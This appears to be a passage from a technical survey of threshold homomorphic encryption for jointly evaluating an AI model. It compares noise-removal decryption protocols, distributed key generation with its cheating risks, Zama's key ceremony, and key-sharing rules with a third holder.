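IND-CPA-D lets the attacker choose any function that the scheme can compute, whereas a real evaluation computes one function that both sides agreed on. In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) object that a definition which ignores the application often forces impractically large parameters. The group includes Micciancio, who helped to invent IND-CPA-D, and several people who work on the OpenFHE library. The group argues that Guo and colleagues misused the library by estimating the noise with one computation and then running a different one. They propose a definition in which the user first declares a class of computations, and the scheme has to be secure only for those.

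This is a fair description of one of Guo and colleagues' two experiments, in which the user expects a few additions and the attacker performs an astronomical number. In the other experiment, which had 100 successes out of 100, both sides ran the same computation, but the estimate was too low because it treated copies of one ciphertext as independent. Declaring the computation in advance helps only if the estimate is right for that computation and its actual inputs.

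Bergamaschi and colleagues take a middle position, accepting average-case estimates if the parties are honest but curious, or if outside checks such as zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves force them to compute honestly. The parties can then choose how much noise to add, how many results to release before changing keys, and how much security to give up. At the low end, the flooding noise is only as large as the noise already in the ciphertext and reduces precision by only one bit. Bergamaschi and colleagues say their results also apply to threshold schemes.

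Their model requires input ciphertexts that are fresh, independent and not reused in another computation. A model test in layout A doesn't meet these requirements. The server runs every question through the same encrypted weights, so errors from those weights can push the noise terms of many answers in the same direction, and the accuracy is the sum of all those answers. A second test would also reuse the encrypted weights. Worst-case estimates are therefore safer in layout A, though they require a larger modulus. In layout B, the weights are not encrypted and the questions can be fresh each time, so the inputs fit the model. But the owner computes alone, so the evaluator would need one of those outside checks before it could rely on an average-case estimate.

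## Can the parties remove the noise instead of hiding it?

Flooding is inefficient because the parties show each other Δm + e and then need far larger noise to hide e. They can avoid this by keeping Δm + e split between them, removing e while the value is still split, and then revealing only Δm. Revealing Δm leaks nothing about the key, since anyone who knows the score m can compute Δm.

In the toy example, the partial decryptions of the result ciphertext (211, 322) were 28 for the owner and 611 for the evaluator. Suppose the parties no longer send these numbers. The owner subtracts its number from 322 and keeps 294, while the evaluator keeps −611, which is 413 modulo 1024. These are shares of the noisy value 707 = 11·64 + 3, and neither share alone reveals anything about it. The parties have to turn them into shares of 11·64 = 704.

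The noise is the remainder of 707 after division by 64, but the parties can't reliably remove it by each subtracting the remainder of its own share. Here the owner would subtract 38 and the evaluator 29, leaving 256 and 384. These add up to 640, which gives a score of 10 instead of 11, because the parties have subtracted 67 in total when the noise is only 3. This error occurs whenever the two remainders add up to 64 or more. Checking for it requires information from both shares, which the parties can't compare openly without leaking information about e.

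General multiparty computation can settle the question bit by bit, but it needs many rounds of messages or a lot of traffic. Two recent protocols need only a few short messages. One computes the wrap exactly, and the other makes it rare.

### Computing the wrap

Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues (2025) at Fhenix, an encrypted-blockchain company, describe the exact method in *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption*. Before decryption, the parties prepare a random number r from 0 to 63. Each holds only a share of r, so neither knows its value. With r = 50, the toy example goes as follows.

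1. Each party uses its key share to compute its share of the noisy value. One of them adds 32, half of Δ, so that the noise can't be negative. The shares now add up to 739, which has a remainder of 35 modulo 64.
2. Each party adds its share of r and reduces the sum modulo 64. They exchange the results and add them up, which cryptographers call opening a value. They see 35 + 50 = 85, or 21 modulo 64. Since r was equally likely to be any of the 64 numbers, 21 tells them nothing about the noise.
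3. The remainder they want is 21 − r, plus 64 if 21 is smaller than r. They compute shares of a bit u that is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Here u = 1, and 21 − 50 + 64 = 35.
4. They subtract their shares of 21 − r + 64u from their shares of the noisy value and open the result. This is 739 − 35 = 704, so the score is 11.

Zyskind and colleagues write z for the noisy value and L for Δ, so in their notation steps 2 and 3 compute z mod L. The hard part is computing the bit u, because the parties have to compare 21 with a number they don't know.

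The parties compare 21 with r, which is 50 here, digit by digit, using tables prepared in advance. In base 8, 21 has the digits 2 and 5, and 50 has the digits 6 and 2. Each digit of r has a table with one entry for every possible digit it might be compared with. The entry is −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether that digit is smaller than, equal to or larger than the digit of r, and each party holds only a share of it. Since 21 is public, both parties know which entries to use. They get shares of −1 for the first digit and of 1 for the second. Each party doubles its first share and adds its second, which gives them shares of −1. This sum is negative, so 21 is smaller than r.

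The method works for any number of digits if the weights are powers of two, because the first differing digit outweighs all later digits combined. To turn the sum into the bit u, the parties mask the sum with another random number, open the masked sum, and take an entry from one last table.

This preparation doesn't depend on the ciphertext, so the parties can do it in an offline phase before the test has finished. They can use each table only once. With a 64-bit modulus, each decryption uses nine tables, and preparing them takes 2,478 multiplications of secret values. Each party sends about 4.5 megabytes for these multiplications with the most efficient method that Zyskind and colleagues found. In the online phase, once the ciphertext exists, the parties open three values, and each party sends 656 bits plus some short commitments.

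The online phase also has to stop a party from changing the score. Zyskind and colleagues ran their tests on SPDZ2k, an existing protocol for computing with shares that tolerates cheating by all parties but one. For every shared value x, the parties also hold shares of αx, where α is a random number that neither party knows. An owner who wants two extra points can add 128 to its share of 704, but it would also have to add 128α to its share of 704α. Without knowing α it has to guess, and at the settings used here a false value passes the check with a probability of about 2^−64. If the check fails, the evaluator stops, so an owner can still block the result.

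These checks add rounds of messages. If the parties run SPDZ2k as written, the three openings take nine rounds. Zyskind and colleagues reduce this to five by overlapping the checks. They believe the overlapped version is secure but leave the proof to later work.

The main security proof holds even when the protocol runs as part of a larger system. Every value that the parties open is either perfectly masked or the result itself, so the small leaks that add up under flooding don't occur. The server can also belong to the owner, as in layout B, because the proof doesn't rely on random choices that the server hides from the parties. But the proof does assume that the parties decrypt only well-formed ciphertexts, since anyone who could get them to decrypt arbitrary ones would soon recover the key from the answers.

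Removing the noise doesn't help if there was too much of it to begin with, because the parties then open a wrong score and attacks that exploit failed decryptions still work. In *TFHE (FHE), ZHEnith (ZK) and Nexus (MPC)*, a talk at the same NIST workshop as Stehlé's, Smart (2026) put the permissible failure probability at 2^−128 for 128-bit security. If the noise follows a bell curve, lowering the probability from 2^−40 to 2^−128 means widening Δ from about 14 standard deviations to about 26. That takes less than one extra bit, compared with 41 for flooding in the two-party example.

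### Making the wrap rare

*Ajax*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), leaves out the comparison. Its random number r is centred on zero, so in the toy example it lies between −32 and 31. The parties hold shares of r modulo 1024 and modulo 64. Suppose r = 20, and the shares modulo 1024 are 700 for the owner and 344 for the evaluator. Reducing these modulo 64 gives shares of 60 and 24.

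| Step | Owner | Evaluator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the noisy value | 294 | 413 | 707 |
| Reduce modulo 64 | 38 | 29 | 3 (mod 64) |
| Add the small share of r | 34 | 53 | 23 (mod 64) |
| Open the sum, 23, and subtract r modulo 1024 | 23 − 700 = 347 | −344 = 680 | 3 (mod 1024) |
| Subtract from the noisy value | 971 | 757 | 704 (mod 1024) |

The parties open the last line and get 704, or 11 points. The only other value they open is 23, the noise plus the mask. Using r converts shares of the noise modulo 64 into shares modulo 1024, a step the naive attempt lacked.

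For this to work, the first modulus must be a multiple of the second. The shares of a value can add up to that value plus 1024, and the extra 1024 disappears modulo 64 because 64 divides it. In the actual scheme, q is a 53-bit prime, so each party first rescales its share to the modulus 2^52, which adds a little noise.

The result is wrong if e + r falls outside the range from −32 to 31. With e = 3, this happens when r is 29, 30 or 31. If r = 30, the sum is 33, which the parties see as −31. They subtract 30, conclude that the noise is −61, and compute 707 + 61 = 768, or 12 points. Since r has 64 possible values, the failure probability is 3/64, or about 4.7%. In general, the probability is |e|/Δ. With Hu and colleagues' parameters, Δ is 2^48 after rescaling, and the failure probability is about 2^−30.27, or one in 1.3 billion.

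A failure also leaks information about the noise. Anyone who knows the true score was 11 can tell from the incorrect result of 12 that the opened value, −31, was really 33. Since r is at most 31, the noise must have been at least 2.

Hu and colleagues contrast their small modulus with the 80 to 128 bits that flooding schemes typically use, but it is small mainly because they accept about 30 bits of statistical security. Ajax's failure probability is |e|/Δ, which has nearly the same form as the smudging bound. If two parties each flood with noise of up to about B = Δ/4, the statistical distance is about |e|/(2B), or 2|e|/Δ, so at equal security Ajax saves about one bit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the ciphertext noise still constrains the choice of modulus, as it does with flooding. Zyskind and colleagues avoid this constraint by computing the wrap, and can use the same parameters as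 a scheme with a single key holder.

Ajax also assumes that the parties follow the protocol. An owner could still raise the score unnoticed by altering its last message. The full version by Hu and colleagues outlines an extension to cover parties who deviate, and a way to make failures rarer. The decryption protocol tolerates snooping by all but one of the parties, but the accompanying key generation needs an honest majority, which an owner and an evaluator alone can't provide.

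### Bootstrapping first, or hiding b

The usual benchmark for both protocols is the flooding scheme from *Noah's Ark* (Dahl, Demmler and colleagues, 2023). The scheme's final bootstrapping, called Switch-n-Squash, moves the ciphertext to a larger modulus and shrinks the noise, after which decryption takes one round.

Zama, the company behind Noah's Ark, uses this method in its encrypted blockchain. It also has a variant that rounds by multiparty computation, but according to Smart this needs many rounds of communication and is slower over long distances. Both variants deliver the result even if some parties cheat, provided that fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt, or fewer than a quarter in some settings (*TFHE, ZHEnith and Nexus*, Ballandras, Bootland and colleagues, 2026). Tolerating one cheat therefore takes at least four parties, so the owner and the evaluator couldn't run Zama's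 protocol by themselves. They could still combine its bootstrapping and noise flooding with an ordinary two-way split of the key, but they would lose the guarantee of a result and need another defence against cheating.

Bondarchuk, Sirdey and colleagues (2026) use a different approach in *Threshold (T)FHE without smudging by means of correct threshold additive HE*. In the toy example, a party that learns the noisy value 707 can find a·s = 639 only because it also knows b = 322. Bondarchuk and colleagues therefore encrypt b under a second scheme, a threshold version of Paillier encryption, which can add encrypted numbers and has no noise. Before b is encrypted, the server sanitises the ciphertext by randomising it until the noise no longer depends on the message.

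Whoever encrypts b has to see it first, which appears to rule out layout B, where the server belongs to the owner. In layout A, the server must not pass b to either party. The security proof is also weaker than simulation security. It shows that ciphertexts stay indistinguishable when the attacker chooses in advance which parties to corrupt, provided that the threshold Paillier scheme has the same property. A large quantum computer would also break Paillier encryption, but there is no known way to break the lattice schemes with one.

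### What the timings compare

| Protocol | Online rounds | Attackers tolerated | Statistical security | Test setting | Time per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyskind and colleagues | 3 openings, 5 rounds with checks | all but one, may deviate | 64 bits | 4 parties on one 128-vCPU machine, 1 ms ping | 8.48 ms, online phase only |
| Hu and colleagues (Ajax) | 2 | all but one, must follow the protocol | about 30 bits | 2 of 3 key holders, an 8-vCPU machine each, 1 ms ping | 0.855 ms with preparation, averaged over 20,000 |
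| Dahl and colleagues (Noah's Ark, 2023) | 1 | fewer than a third, may deviate | about 40 bits | 4 parties, 128-core machine | 315.62 ms, or 242.44 ms at the fastest settings |
| Noah's Ark in production, from Smart | 1 | fewer than a third, may deviate | – | 13 parties, cloud servers that also do other work | 26 ms for bootstrapping plus 1.25 ms for decryption, both averaged |

Zyskind and colleagues use the first and third rows to derive a latency up to 37 times lower than that of Noah's Ark. They also report about 20,000 times the throughput, at 64,319 decryptions per second compared with 3.18.

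The second figure depends heavily on an assumption. Zyskind and colleagues had no public code to run, so they took the latency from the 2023 paper and assumed that a machine handles one decryption at a time. *Unlocking Private DeFi With the Next Generation of Threshold FHE Decryption* (2025), an announcement from their company, Fhenix, lists competing approaches at 11 to 14 decryptions per second, which would cut the advantage to roughly 5,000. Zama's production servers can decrypt 3,000 to 9,000 ciphertexts per second with 13 parties if they do nothing else and the bootstrapping is already done. Zyskind and colleagues measured 10,915 per second with 16 parties, which is close to the top of that range.

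Both sets of figures exclude the slowest step. Zama can't bootstrap a ciphertext before it exists, so for a single score this step delays the result. Zyskind and colleagues can do their preparation earlier, but it takes 4.5 megabytes per decryption. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can therefore support preparation for only about 28 decryptions each second, and the rate of 64,319 lasts only until the prepared tables run out.

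The latency advantage depends on how far apart the parties are. When the ping time is 10 ms instead of 1 ms, Zyskind and colleagues' decryption takes 55.6 ms, nearly all of it spent waiting for messages. If the same trend holds, it would take about half a second at a ping time of 100 ms, which is realistic for parties on different continents. Noah's Ark takes 292 ms over such a connection at its fastest settings, because it needs only one round.

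Ajax's 0.9 ms is an average over a batch of 20,000 ciphertexts that took about 17 seconds in total, so it doesn't mean that a party could get a single score within a millisecond. The online part averages 0.003 ms per ciphertext, although one message takes about half a millisecond to arrive. However, the 0.9 ms includes preparation, while Zyskind and colleagues' 8.48 ms does not. Hu and colleagues report a 284-fold speedup over Noah's Ark with two decrypting parties on a fast network, but only a 5.7-fold speedup with 14 on a slow one. They concede that the comparison "is not fair", since Noah's Ark also withstands parties who deviate from the protocol.

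### Which differences matter for a model test

An evaluation might release one score, or a few dozen if it reports scores by subject. Even at the 2023 speed of Noah's Ark, decrypting a few dozen ciphertexts takes seconds, while running the model under encryption takes far longer. The parties should therefore choose a decryption protocol based on how it affects the encrypted run and which attackers it protects against.

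How much time the parties save by removing the noise depends on the scheme. In BFV, the larger modulus needed for flooding slows every multiplication, and removing the noise by the exact method avoids nearly all of that slowdown. In TFHE, Noah's Ark already confines the large modulus to one bootstrapping at the end, so removing the noise would save less than a second per score. The better reason to choose Zyskind and colleagues' protocol for TFHE is that it works with two parties and catches a party that cheats.

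Exact rounding should also help with CKKS if the result is a pass or a fail. It gives the right bit as long as the error is below one half, so a bit with an initial error of 0.1 would not need the rounds of cleaning that flooding required. With Ajax, the same error would flip the bit up to 10% of the time, and bringing the failure probability down to about 2^−30 would take four rounds of cleaning.

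The server should still extract the score into a separate ciphertext before decryption. Zyskind and colleagues' figures are for a single number, and if the parties decrypted all 8,192 coefficients of a polynomial ciphertext, the preparation would grow from 4.5 megabytes to 37 gigabytes per party.

Throughput matters if people have to grade the model's written answers, as AVERI's staff did. If the answers filled a million ciphertexts, Noah's Ark would need more than three and a half days to decrypt them at the 2023 speed, and the bootstrapping alone would take about seven hours at Zama's production speed. Zyskind and colleagues' online phase would take 16 seconds, but each party would first have to send 4.5 terabytes of data to prepare for it.

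## How is a joint key made without anyone holding it whole?

The decryption protocols above start with parties that already hold key shares. Many papers assume that a trusted dealer provides these shares. The dealer runs the ordinary key generation, splits the secret key into random shares, gives one to each party and deletes the original. This is fast and gives a key of standard quality, but nobody can check the deletion. A dealer who keeps a copy can decrypt everything encrypted under that key, even years later, so the owner and the evaluator would have to trust the dealer more than they trust each other.

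Distributed key generation (DKG) removes the need for a dealer. *PANTHERIA* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2026), the outline of a planned submission to NIST, considers three alternatives to a dealer.

| Method | Who makes the secret | Messages | Resulting key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted dealer | the dealer | one private message per holder | standard |
| Adding up shares | each holder draws its own share | two public rounds | more noise, larger secret |
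| Adding up shares that are also Shamir-shared | each holder draws its own share | two public rounds plus private messages | as above, but t of n holders can decrypt |
| Full multiparty computation | all holders together, bit by bit | many rounds, heavy traffic | standard or close to it |

Shamir sharing helps when some holders may be missing at decryption. *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2022) adds it to the additive method without needing a dealer. Shamir sharing has no benefit when the only holders are an owner and an evaluator who must both decrypt. They have to choose between adding up their shares and computing the key jointly.

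### Adding up two keys

*Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) applied the additive idea of Asharov and colleagues to the polynomial schemes. In the steps below, every letter stands for a polynomial with coefficients modulo q.

1. The parties derive a public random a from an agreed string, using a hash function.
2. Party i draws a secret share s_i, whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and noise e_i with a standard deviation of about 3.2.
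3. It publishes b_i = −a·s_i + e_i.
4. Everybody adds up the published values:

b = b1 + b2 = −a·(s1 + s2) + (e1 + e2).

The pair (b, a) is an ordinary public key for the secret s = s1 + s2, which nobody has computed. Each b_i is the same kind of noisy equation that protects any lattice-based public key, so the parties can exchange them publicly, as long as each knows who sent what. Neither party may choose a alone, because a party that did could hide a trapdoor in it and solve the other's equation.

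This example again uses single numbers, with q = 1024, Δ = 64 and a = 395. The owner draws the secret s1 = 1 and noise 2, and publishes −395 + 2, which is 631 modulo 1024. The evaluator also draws a secret of 1, with noise −1, and publishes −395 − 1, which is 628 modulo 1024. The two published values add up to 235 modulo 1024. This equals −395·2 + 1 modulo 1024, so the joint secret is 2 and the joint noise is 1.

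To encrypt a score m = 11, a sender draws three small numbers u, f and g and computes

c0 = b·u + Δm + f and c1 = a·u + g.

With u = 1, f = 2 and g = 1, the ciphertext is (941, 396). Because of the minus sign in the key, decryption adds the product with s instead of subtracting it. This gives 941 + 396·2 = 1,733, or 709 modulo 1024, which is 11·64 + 5. The noise of 5 is the sum of e·u = 1, f = 2 and g·s = 2. The last term grows with the secret, and the joint secret here is already larger than either party's share.

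### Keys for multiplying and rotating

The public key is enough for encrypting and adding. When a server multiplies two ciphertexts (c0, c1) and (d0, d1), decryption would have to compute

(c0 + c1·s)(d0 + d1·s) = c0·d0 + (c0·d1 + c1·d0)·s + c1·d1·s².

To get the s² term back into the usual two-part format, the server needs the part of the evaluation key called the relinearisation key, which is an encryption of s². With two parties,

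s² = s1² + 2·s1·s2 + s2²,

and neither party can compute the middle term, because it needs both shares. Mouchet and colleagues solve this in two rounds, with a fresh public random a and a public scaling factor w. (The real protocol runs several values of w in parallel.)

In round one, party i draws another small random u_i and publishes

h_i = −a·u_i + w·s_i + noise and k_i = a·s_i + noise.

The parties add these up to get h and k, which contain the sums u and s. In round two, party i publishes

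s_i·h + noise and (u_i − s_i)·k + noise.

Adding up all four messages of the second round gives, apart from noise,

s·h + (u − s)·k = (−a·u·s + w·s²) + (a·u·s − a·s²) = w·s² − s·k.

The terms with u cancel, and the result, together with k, is an encryption of w·s² under s. A party can't send its second message early, because it has to multiply its own share by a sum that contains the other party's share. Passelègue, in *Concerning Lattice-Based Cryptography, and other matters*, mentions newer protocols that need only one round, but their evaluation keys have an unusual form and slow the computation.

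The noise in this calculation includes the products of s and u with the first-round noise. For two parties and polynomials of 8,192 coefficients, it is about 200 times the noise in a relinearisation key made by a single holder. Implementations usually switch to a larger modulus during relinearisation, which absorbs most of the extra noise.

A model test also needs rotation keys. One ciphertext holds thousands of values, and addition and multiplication act on each position separately. To count the correct answers, the server must add values in different positions. It rotates the ciphertext by one place and adds it to the original, then repeats this on the result with two places, four and so on, so 8,192 values take 13 rotations. Multiplying by a weight matrix also needs rotations. Rotating a ciphertext also rotates the secret that decrypts it. A rotation key, which encrypts the rotated secret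 under the original one, switches the ciphertext back to the original secret. The rotation of s1 + s2 is the rotation of s1 plus the rotation of s2, with no products of the parties' secrets, so the parties can make a joint rotation key in a single round, though each rotation distance needs its own key.

In a two-party test with 8,192 coefficients and a 218-bit modulus, Mouchet and colleagues needed 0.59 seconds and 42.93 megabytes of traffic per party for the entire setup, not counting network delays. Rotation keys accounted for about three quarters of this. With eight parties, the time rose to 0.69 seconds and the traffic per party stayed the same. Those keys supported a computation with a multiplicative depth of one, far less than a language model needs. Passelègue puts the evaluation key for CKKS with bootstrapping at 5 to 10 gigabytes. If each party's contribution is about as large, sending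 it takes 40 to 80 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, which is still short for keys that the parties can reuse.

### The party that speaks last

This assumes that both parties draw their shares honestly. Suppose the evaluator waits until the owner has published 631. It privately makes a key pair with secret −1 and noise 3, so the public part is 395 + 3 = 398. It then publishes 398 − 631, which is 791 modulo 1024. The two published values sum to 398 modulo 1024, so the "joint" key is the evaluator's own.

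To the owner, 791 looks like any other random number. If the owner encrypts its weights under 398, the evaluator can read them all without the owner's help. The evaluator doesn't know a share that matches 791, but it can hide this by letting the owner send first in every later round and then sending whatever makes the sum correct.

The relinearisation protocol is even more vulnerable. An evaluator that sends its message last in round one can choose it so that h is the constant 256, a quarter of q. In round two, the owner publishes s1·h plus a little noise. Each coefficient of that message is close to −256, 0 or 256, so the evaluator can read off the owner's share. Mouchet and colleagues claim only passive security, so this attack doesn't contradict them, but an owner and an evaluator with money or reputation at stake shouldn't run the protocol as written.

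Commitments defend against this and add only a round of very short messages for every round they protect. Each party first publishes a hash of its message with some random padding, and reveals the message only after receiving the other party's hash. The evaluator would then have to settle on 791 before seeing 631, so it could no longer cancel the owner's contribution.

However, a hash doesn't show that the committed message is well formed. An evaluator could commit to a random number that corresponds to no small secret, and the parties would find out only when decryption produced nonsense, possibly after paying for the whole test. To prevent this, each party has to prove in zero knowledge that it knows a small s_i and e_i that produce its b_i, and that it used the same s_i in every later message. This proof also stops the subtraction attack, because the evaluator doesn't know a small secret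 and error that produce 791.

Asharov and colleagues use proofs without commitments to save rounds. The last party can then still pick its share after seeing the other's, and they concede that the joint key "may not be at all distributed like a correct public key". They show that encryption under it stays secure if senders add large smudging noise to their ciphertexts. Their efficient proofs also allow a cheating party to use larger noise than an honest one would, so the parameters need a margin. Using both commitments and proofs seems better for a two-party evaluation, since it can easily handle the extra messages and I/O delays of a second matter little in a setup that happens once.

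Mouchet and colleagues consider proofs for the key-generation steps practical because the underlying computations are simple. But as of January 2026, the open-source threshold versions that Alexandru and colleagues describe in *PANTHERIA* were only passively secure, and the team was still planning to add proofs for key generation.

### More parties, more noise

When the parties add up their keys, they also add up their noise, even if all of them are honest. With n parties, the variance of the noise in the public key is n times as large as with one, and the standard deviation is √n times as large. That is a factor of 1.4, or half a bit, for two parties and 5.7, or two and a half bits, for 32.

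Hu and colleagues reduce this growth in Ajax by keeping the parties' contributions secret-shared and revealing only the total. In the additive protocol, every b_i is public, so each one needs enough noise to protect its share by itself. In Ajax, an attacker who controls t of the n parties knows their noise and can subtract it, so the noise of the n − t honest parties must be large enough in total. Each party can draw noise with a variance of only σ/(n − t), where σ is the variance that a single key would need. If slightly more than half of the parties are honest, the total variance is at most about 2σ, however many parties there are.

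In practice, a computer can't accurately sample a bell curve over whole numbers if the curve is too narrow. With the parameters Hu and colleagues chose, each party therefore needs a variance of at least 0.038σ. The growth factor is max(0.038n, 2) instead of n, so it stays at 2 for up to 52 parties.

The parties also generate the secret jointly. They produce shared random bits that nobody knows and subtract one bit from another, which gives −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The resulting key has the same form as an ordinary one. On a fast local network, key generation took 17.6 seconds for three parties and 91.9 seconds for 21. On a slow network with a ping time of 100 ms, it took 218.6 and 908 seconds. The bootstrapping key accounted for about 99% of the traffic.

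An owner and an evaluator can't provide the honest majority that Ajax requires here, and they wouldn't benefit from the noise reduction anyway. With n = 2 and t = 1, the one honest party has to supply all the noise, so the factor is 2 with either method.

### Secrets that are no longer sparse

The other drawback is that adding the secrets can make the joint secret larger. In the toy example, 1 + 1 gave 2, which is outside the range from −1 to 1. A larger secret makes little difference to a short BFV computation, but it can slow CKKS bootstrapping considerably.

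Bootstrapping in CKKS starts by treating a ciphertext modulo q as a ciphertext modulo something much larger. Since the sum c0 + c1·s no longer wraps around at q, it now contains an unwanted multiple of q:

c0 + c1·s = Δm + e + q·I.

The server has to remove q·I under encryption, using a polynomial that approximates reduction modulo q. The wider the range of I, the more multiplications this takes. If s has h coefficients equal to 1 or −1 and the rest are zero, the coefficients of I have a standard deviation of about √((h + 1)/12). An ordinary ternary secret with 65,536 coefficients has about 43,700 that are nonzero, which gives a standard deviation of about 60. A sparse secret with 32 nonzero coefficients gives 1.7.

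Sparse secret keys are weaker, so fast implementations use two keys. The server keeps the data encrypted under a dense key and switches to a sparse key only for the part of bootstrapping where the modulus is small enough for the sparse key to be safe. Passelègue writes that all competitive CKKS implementations do this, and *TUTTI* (2026), a design that bootstraps in under 3 milliseconds on ordinary processors, also relies on it.

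If 32 parties each draw a sparse secret with 32 nonzero coefficients, the sum has about 1,000 of them. Passelègue estimates that bootstrapping with a summed key would reduce throughput by at least 71% for 32 parties. The parties can't save work by covering only part of the range of I, because bootstrapping would then fail more often, and observed failures leak the key. Many implementations therefore replace bootstrapping with an interactive step, in which the parties jointly decrypt a masked ciphertext and re-encrypt it. Both parties would have to stay online throughout the test and exchange messages at every refresh.

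*Distributed Key Generation for Efficient Threshold-CKKS* (Min, Hanrot and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give the parties shares of a properly sparse key by running key generation under homomorphic encryption.

1. The parties use the two-round additive protocol to make a temporary joint key. It has a dense secret and is slow to compute with, but they need it only briefly.
2. Each party encrypts a string of random bits under this key. A server adds the strings modulo 2, so the result is random if even one party chose its bits honestly.
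3. Still under encryption, the server turns the random bits into a sparse secret and a denser one for general use.
4. In a third round, the parties decrypt in such a way that each gets only a share of the new secrets. They also produce most of the new evaluation key.
5. In a fourth round, they make the relinearisation key.

The third step is the hard one because the sparse secret must have exactly the prescribed number of nonzero coefficients. Too few would weaken the secret, and too many would make bootstrapping fail more often. The server creates encrypted vectors that each contain a single 1 in a random position, then combines them. When 32 positions are chosen at random from 65,536, two are the same about 0.8% of the time, so Min and colleagues designed a rejection step that still yields the right number of nonzero coefficients. The whole process needs only two bootstrappings.

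For 32 parties, Passelègue reports that the main computation takes a little over five minutes on a single processor thread, and Stehlé reported 2.1 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card in a talk. Min and colleagues report about 2 seconds for up to 1,024 parties. These times exclude sending the messages. Afterwards, computation is as fast as with an ordinary CKKS key and loses less than two bits of precision. Variants with two or three rounds do more of the key generation under encryption.

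The problem is much smaller with two parties. The sum of two sparse secrets has about 64 nonzero coefficients, and the standard deviation of I rises from 1.7 to 2.3, compared with 9.2 for 32 parties. The loss of throughput should therefore be far below 71%, though none of these sources measured it. An owner and an evaluator could start with plain addition, but if a test takes many hours of bootstrapping, even a gain of a few percent would justify two extra rounds and 2 seconds of GPU time.

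### The Zama ceremony

From November 25 to 28, 2025, 13 organisations jointly made the keys for the main network of Zama's encrypted blockchain. Their work shows what the most demanding version of this task requires. Zama reports the following figures.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Operators | 13, of which up to 4 could be offline or malicious |
| Offline phase | 54 hours 5 minutes |
| Online phase | 25 minutes |
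| Data sent per party | 10.5 terabytes |
| Memory per party | 24 GB offline, 50 GB online |
| Network | 1 gigabit per second |

In the offline phase, the operators produced the shared random values that the online phase used. Sending 10.5 terabytes over such a connection takes more than 23 hours even at full speed, so a faster processor could not have cut the ceremony to minutes.

Ajax makes keys for the same family of schemes and took 91.9 seconds for 21 parties at the same bandwidth, about 2,100 times less than Zama's protocol. On the slow network, which is closer to the conditions between 13 separate organisations, the ratio is still above 200. These ratios are rough because the parameters differ, but most of the gap is due to Zama's requirements for its protocol.

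One requirement was robustness, meaning that Zama's operators had to be able to finish with correct keys even if four of them crashed or sent false messages. Ajax, by contrast, assumes that everybody follows the steps. Zama argues that restarting whenever an operator failed would have made it nearly impossible to finish. The protocol therefore has to detect false values in every part of the key and correct them using the other operators' shares. In practice, no operator crashed, dropped out or sent an invalid message, so these protections were never needed.

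Zama also wanted keys that perform like those from the standard algorithm, because a worse key would hurt the performance of every later computation on the blockchain. The operators therefore had to generate the secret and the noise jointly, inside the multiparty computation, rather than add up keys they had made independently. Sampling from a bell curve is inefficient in such a computation, so Zama's version of TFHE draws its noise almost uniformly from a range between −2^b and 2^b, as Ballandras and colleagues explain, with little effect on security.

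This was harder still because TFHE computes modulo a power of two, where dividing by even numbers is impossible. The sharing method has to divide by differences between the numbers assigned to the parties, some of which are even. The operators therefore computed in a larger structure called a Galois ring. For 13 parties, each element of this ring consists of at least four ordinary numbers.

The operators also ran their software inside AWS Nitro enclaves as a second layer of defence. Amazon's key service stored the shares in encrypted form and released them only to enclaves running the approved software, and each enclave connected only to others running unmodified code. If an enclave leaked, the attacker would get one operator's share, and the protocol would still protect the key against up to four dishonest operators. Five colluding operators could normally reconstruct a key shared this way,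 so only the enclaves protect the key against them. Since all 13 machines ran on Amazon's cloud, that protection depends on Amazon.

### What two parties can leave out

An owner and an evaluator can't have robustness, but they hardly need it during key generation. If one of them drops out or fails a proof, nobody has encrypted anything yet, so they can start again with new keys. Restarting takes them seconds or minutes, whereas Zama's operators would have lost days.

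Adding two parties' secrets produces a key that is not of standard quality, and how much this matters depends on the scheme. In BFV and CKKS, it adds a little noise and makes bootstrapping somewhat slower. In TFHE, bootstrapping takes one step for every bit of the secret key, and the simplest way to handle a sum of two secrets is to go through the bits of both, which doubles the number of steps. Because nearly all the work in TFHE is bootstrapping, a test would take about twice as long. For a long test, it would take less computation to generate a standard binary key once, using a two-party computation that stops when it detects cheating.

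The enclaves are also optional if key generation includes commitments and proofs, so an evaluator that chose encryption because it didn't trust enclaves can leave them out. If both sides accept enclaves as an extra safeguard, each should run its own, and the two should use hardware from different providers so that no single company can access both key shares.

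## What changes when a third party holds a share of the key?

If only the owner and the evaluator hold shares, either can end the evaluation by losing its share or refusing to use it. A backup copy protects against loss but not against refusal. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (Chang and Li, 2025) also mentions devices that drop off the network and attackers who force a holder offline. When every holder has to take part, an attacker can block the evaluation by stopping only one of them.

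A neutral body, such as a government institute or an auditor, could hold a third share, with any two of the three enough to decrypt. If the evaluator read the score and then withheld its partial decryption, the owner could get the second one it needs from the neutral body. A third holder also provides the honest majority that Ajax's key generation and Asharov and colleagues' fairness guarantee require, as long as at most one of the three cheats.

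The drawback is that the neutral body and one rival can together decrypt everything under the joint key without the other rival. In layout A, that includes the weights. They would need a copy of the ciphertexts, but they could then decrypt them without the owner noticing.

### Choosing who must take part

The parties don't have to treat all three holders alike. They can also require one particular holder for every decryption.

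| Rule | Shares that can be lost | Who can block a score | Who can read the questions without the evaluator | Who can read encrypted weights without the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-out-of-2 | none | owner or evaluator | nobody | nobody |
| 3-out-of-3 | none | any holder | nobody | nobody |
| 2-out-of-3 | any one | any two together | owner and neutral body | evaluator and neutral body |
| Owner plus one other | evaluator's or neutral body's | owner, or the other two together | owner and neutral body | nobody |
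| Evaluator plus one other | owner's or neutral body's | evaluator, or the other two together | nobody | evaluator and neutral body |

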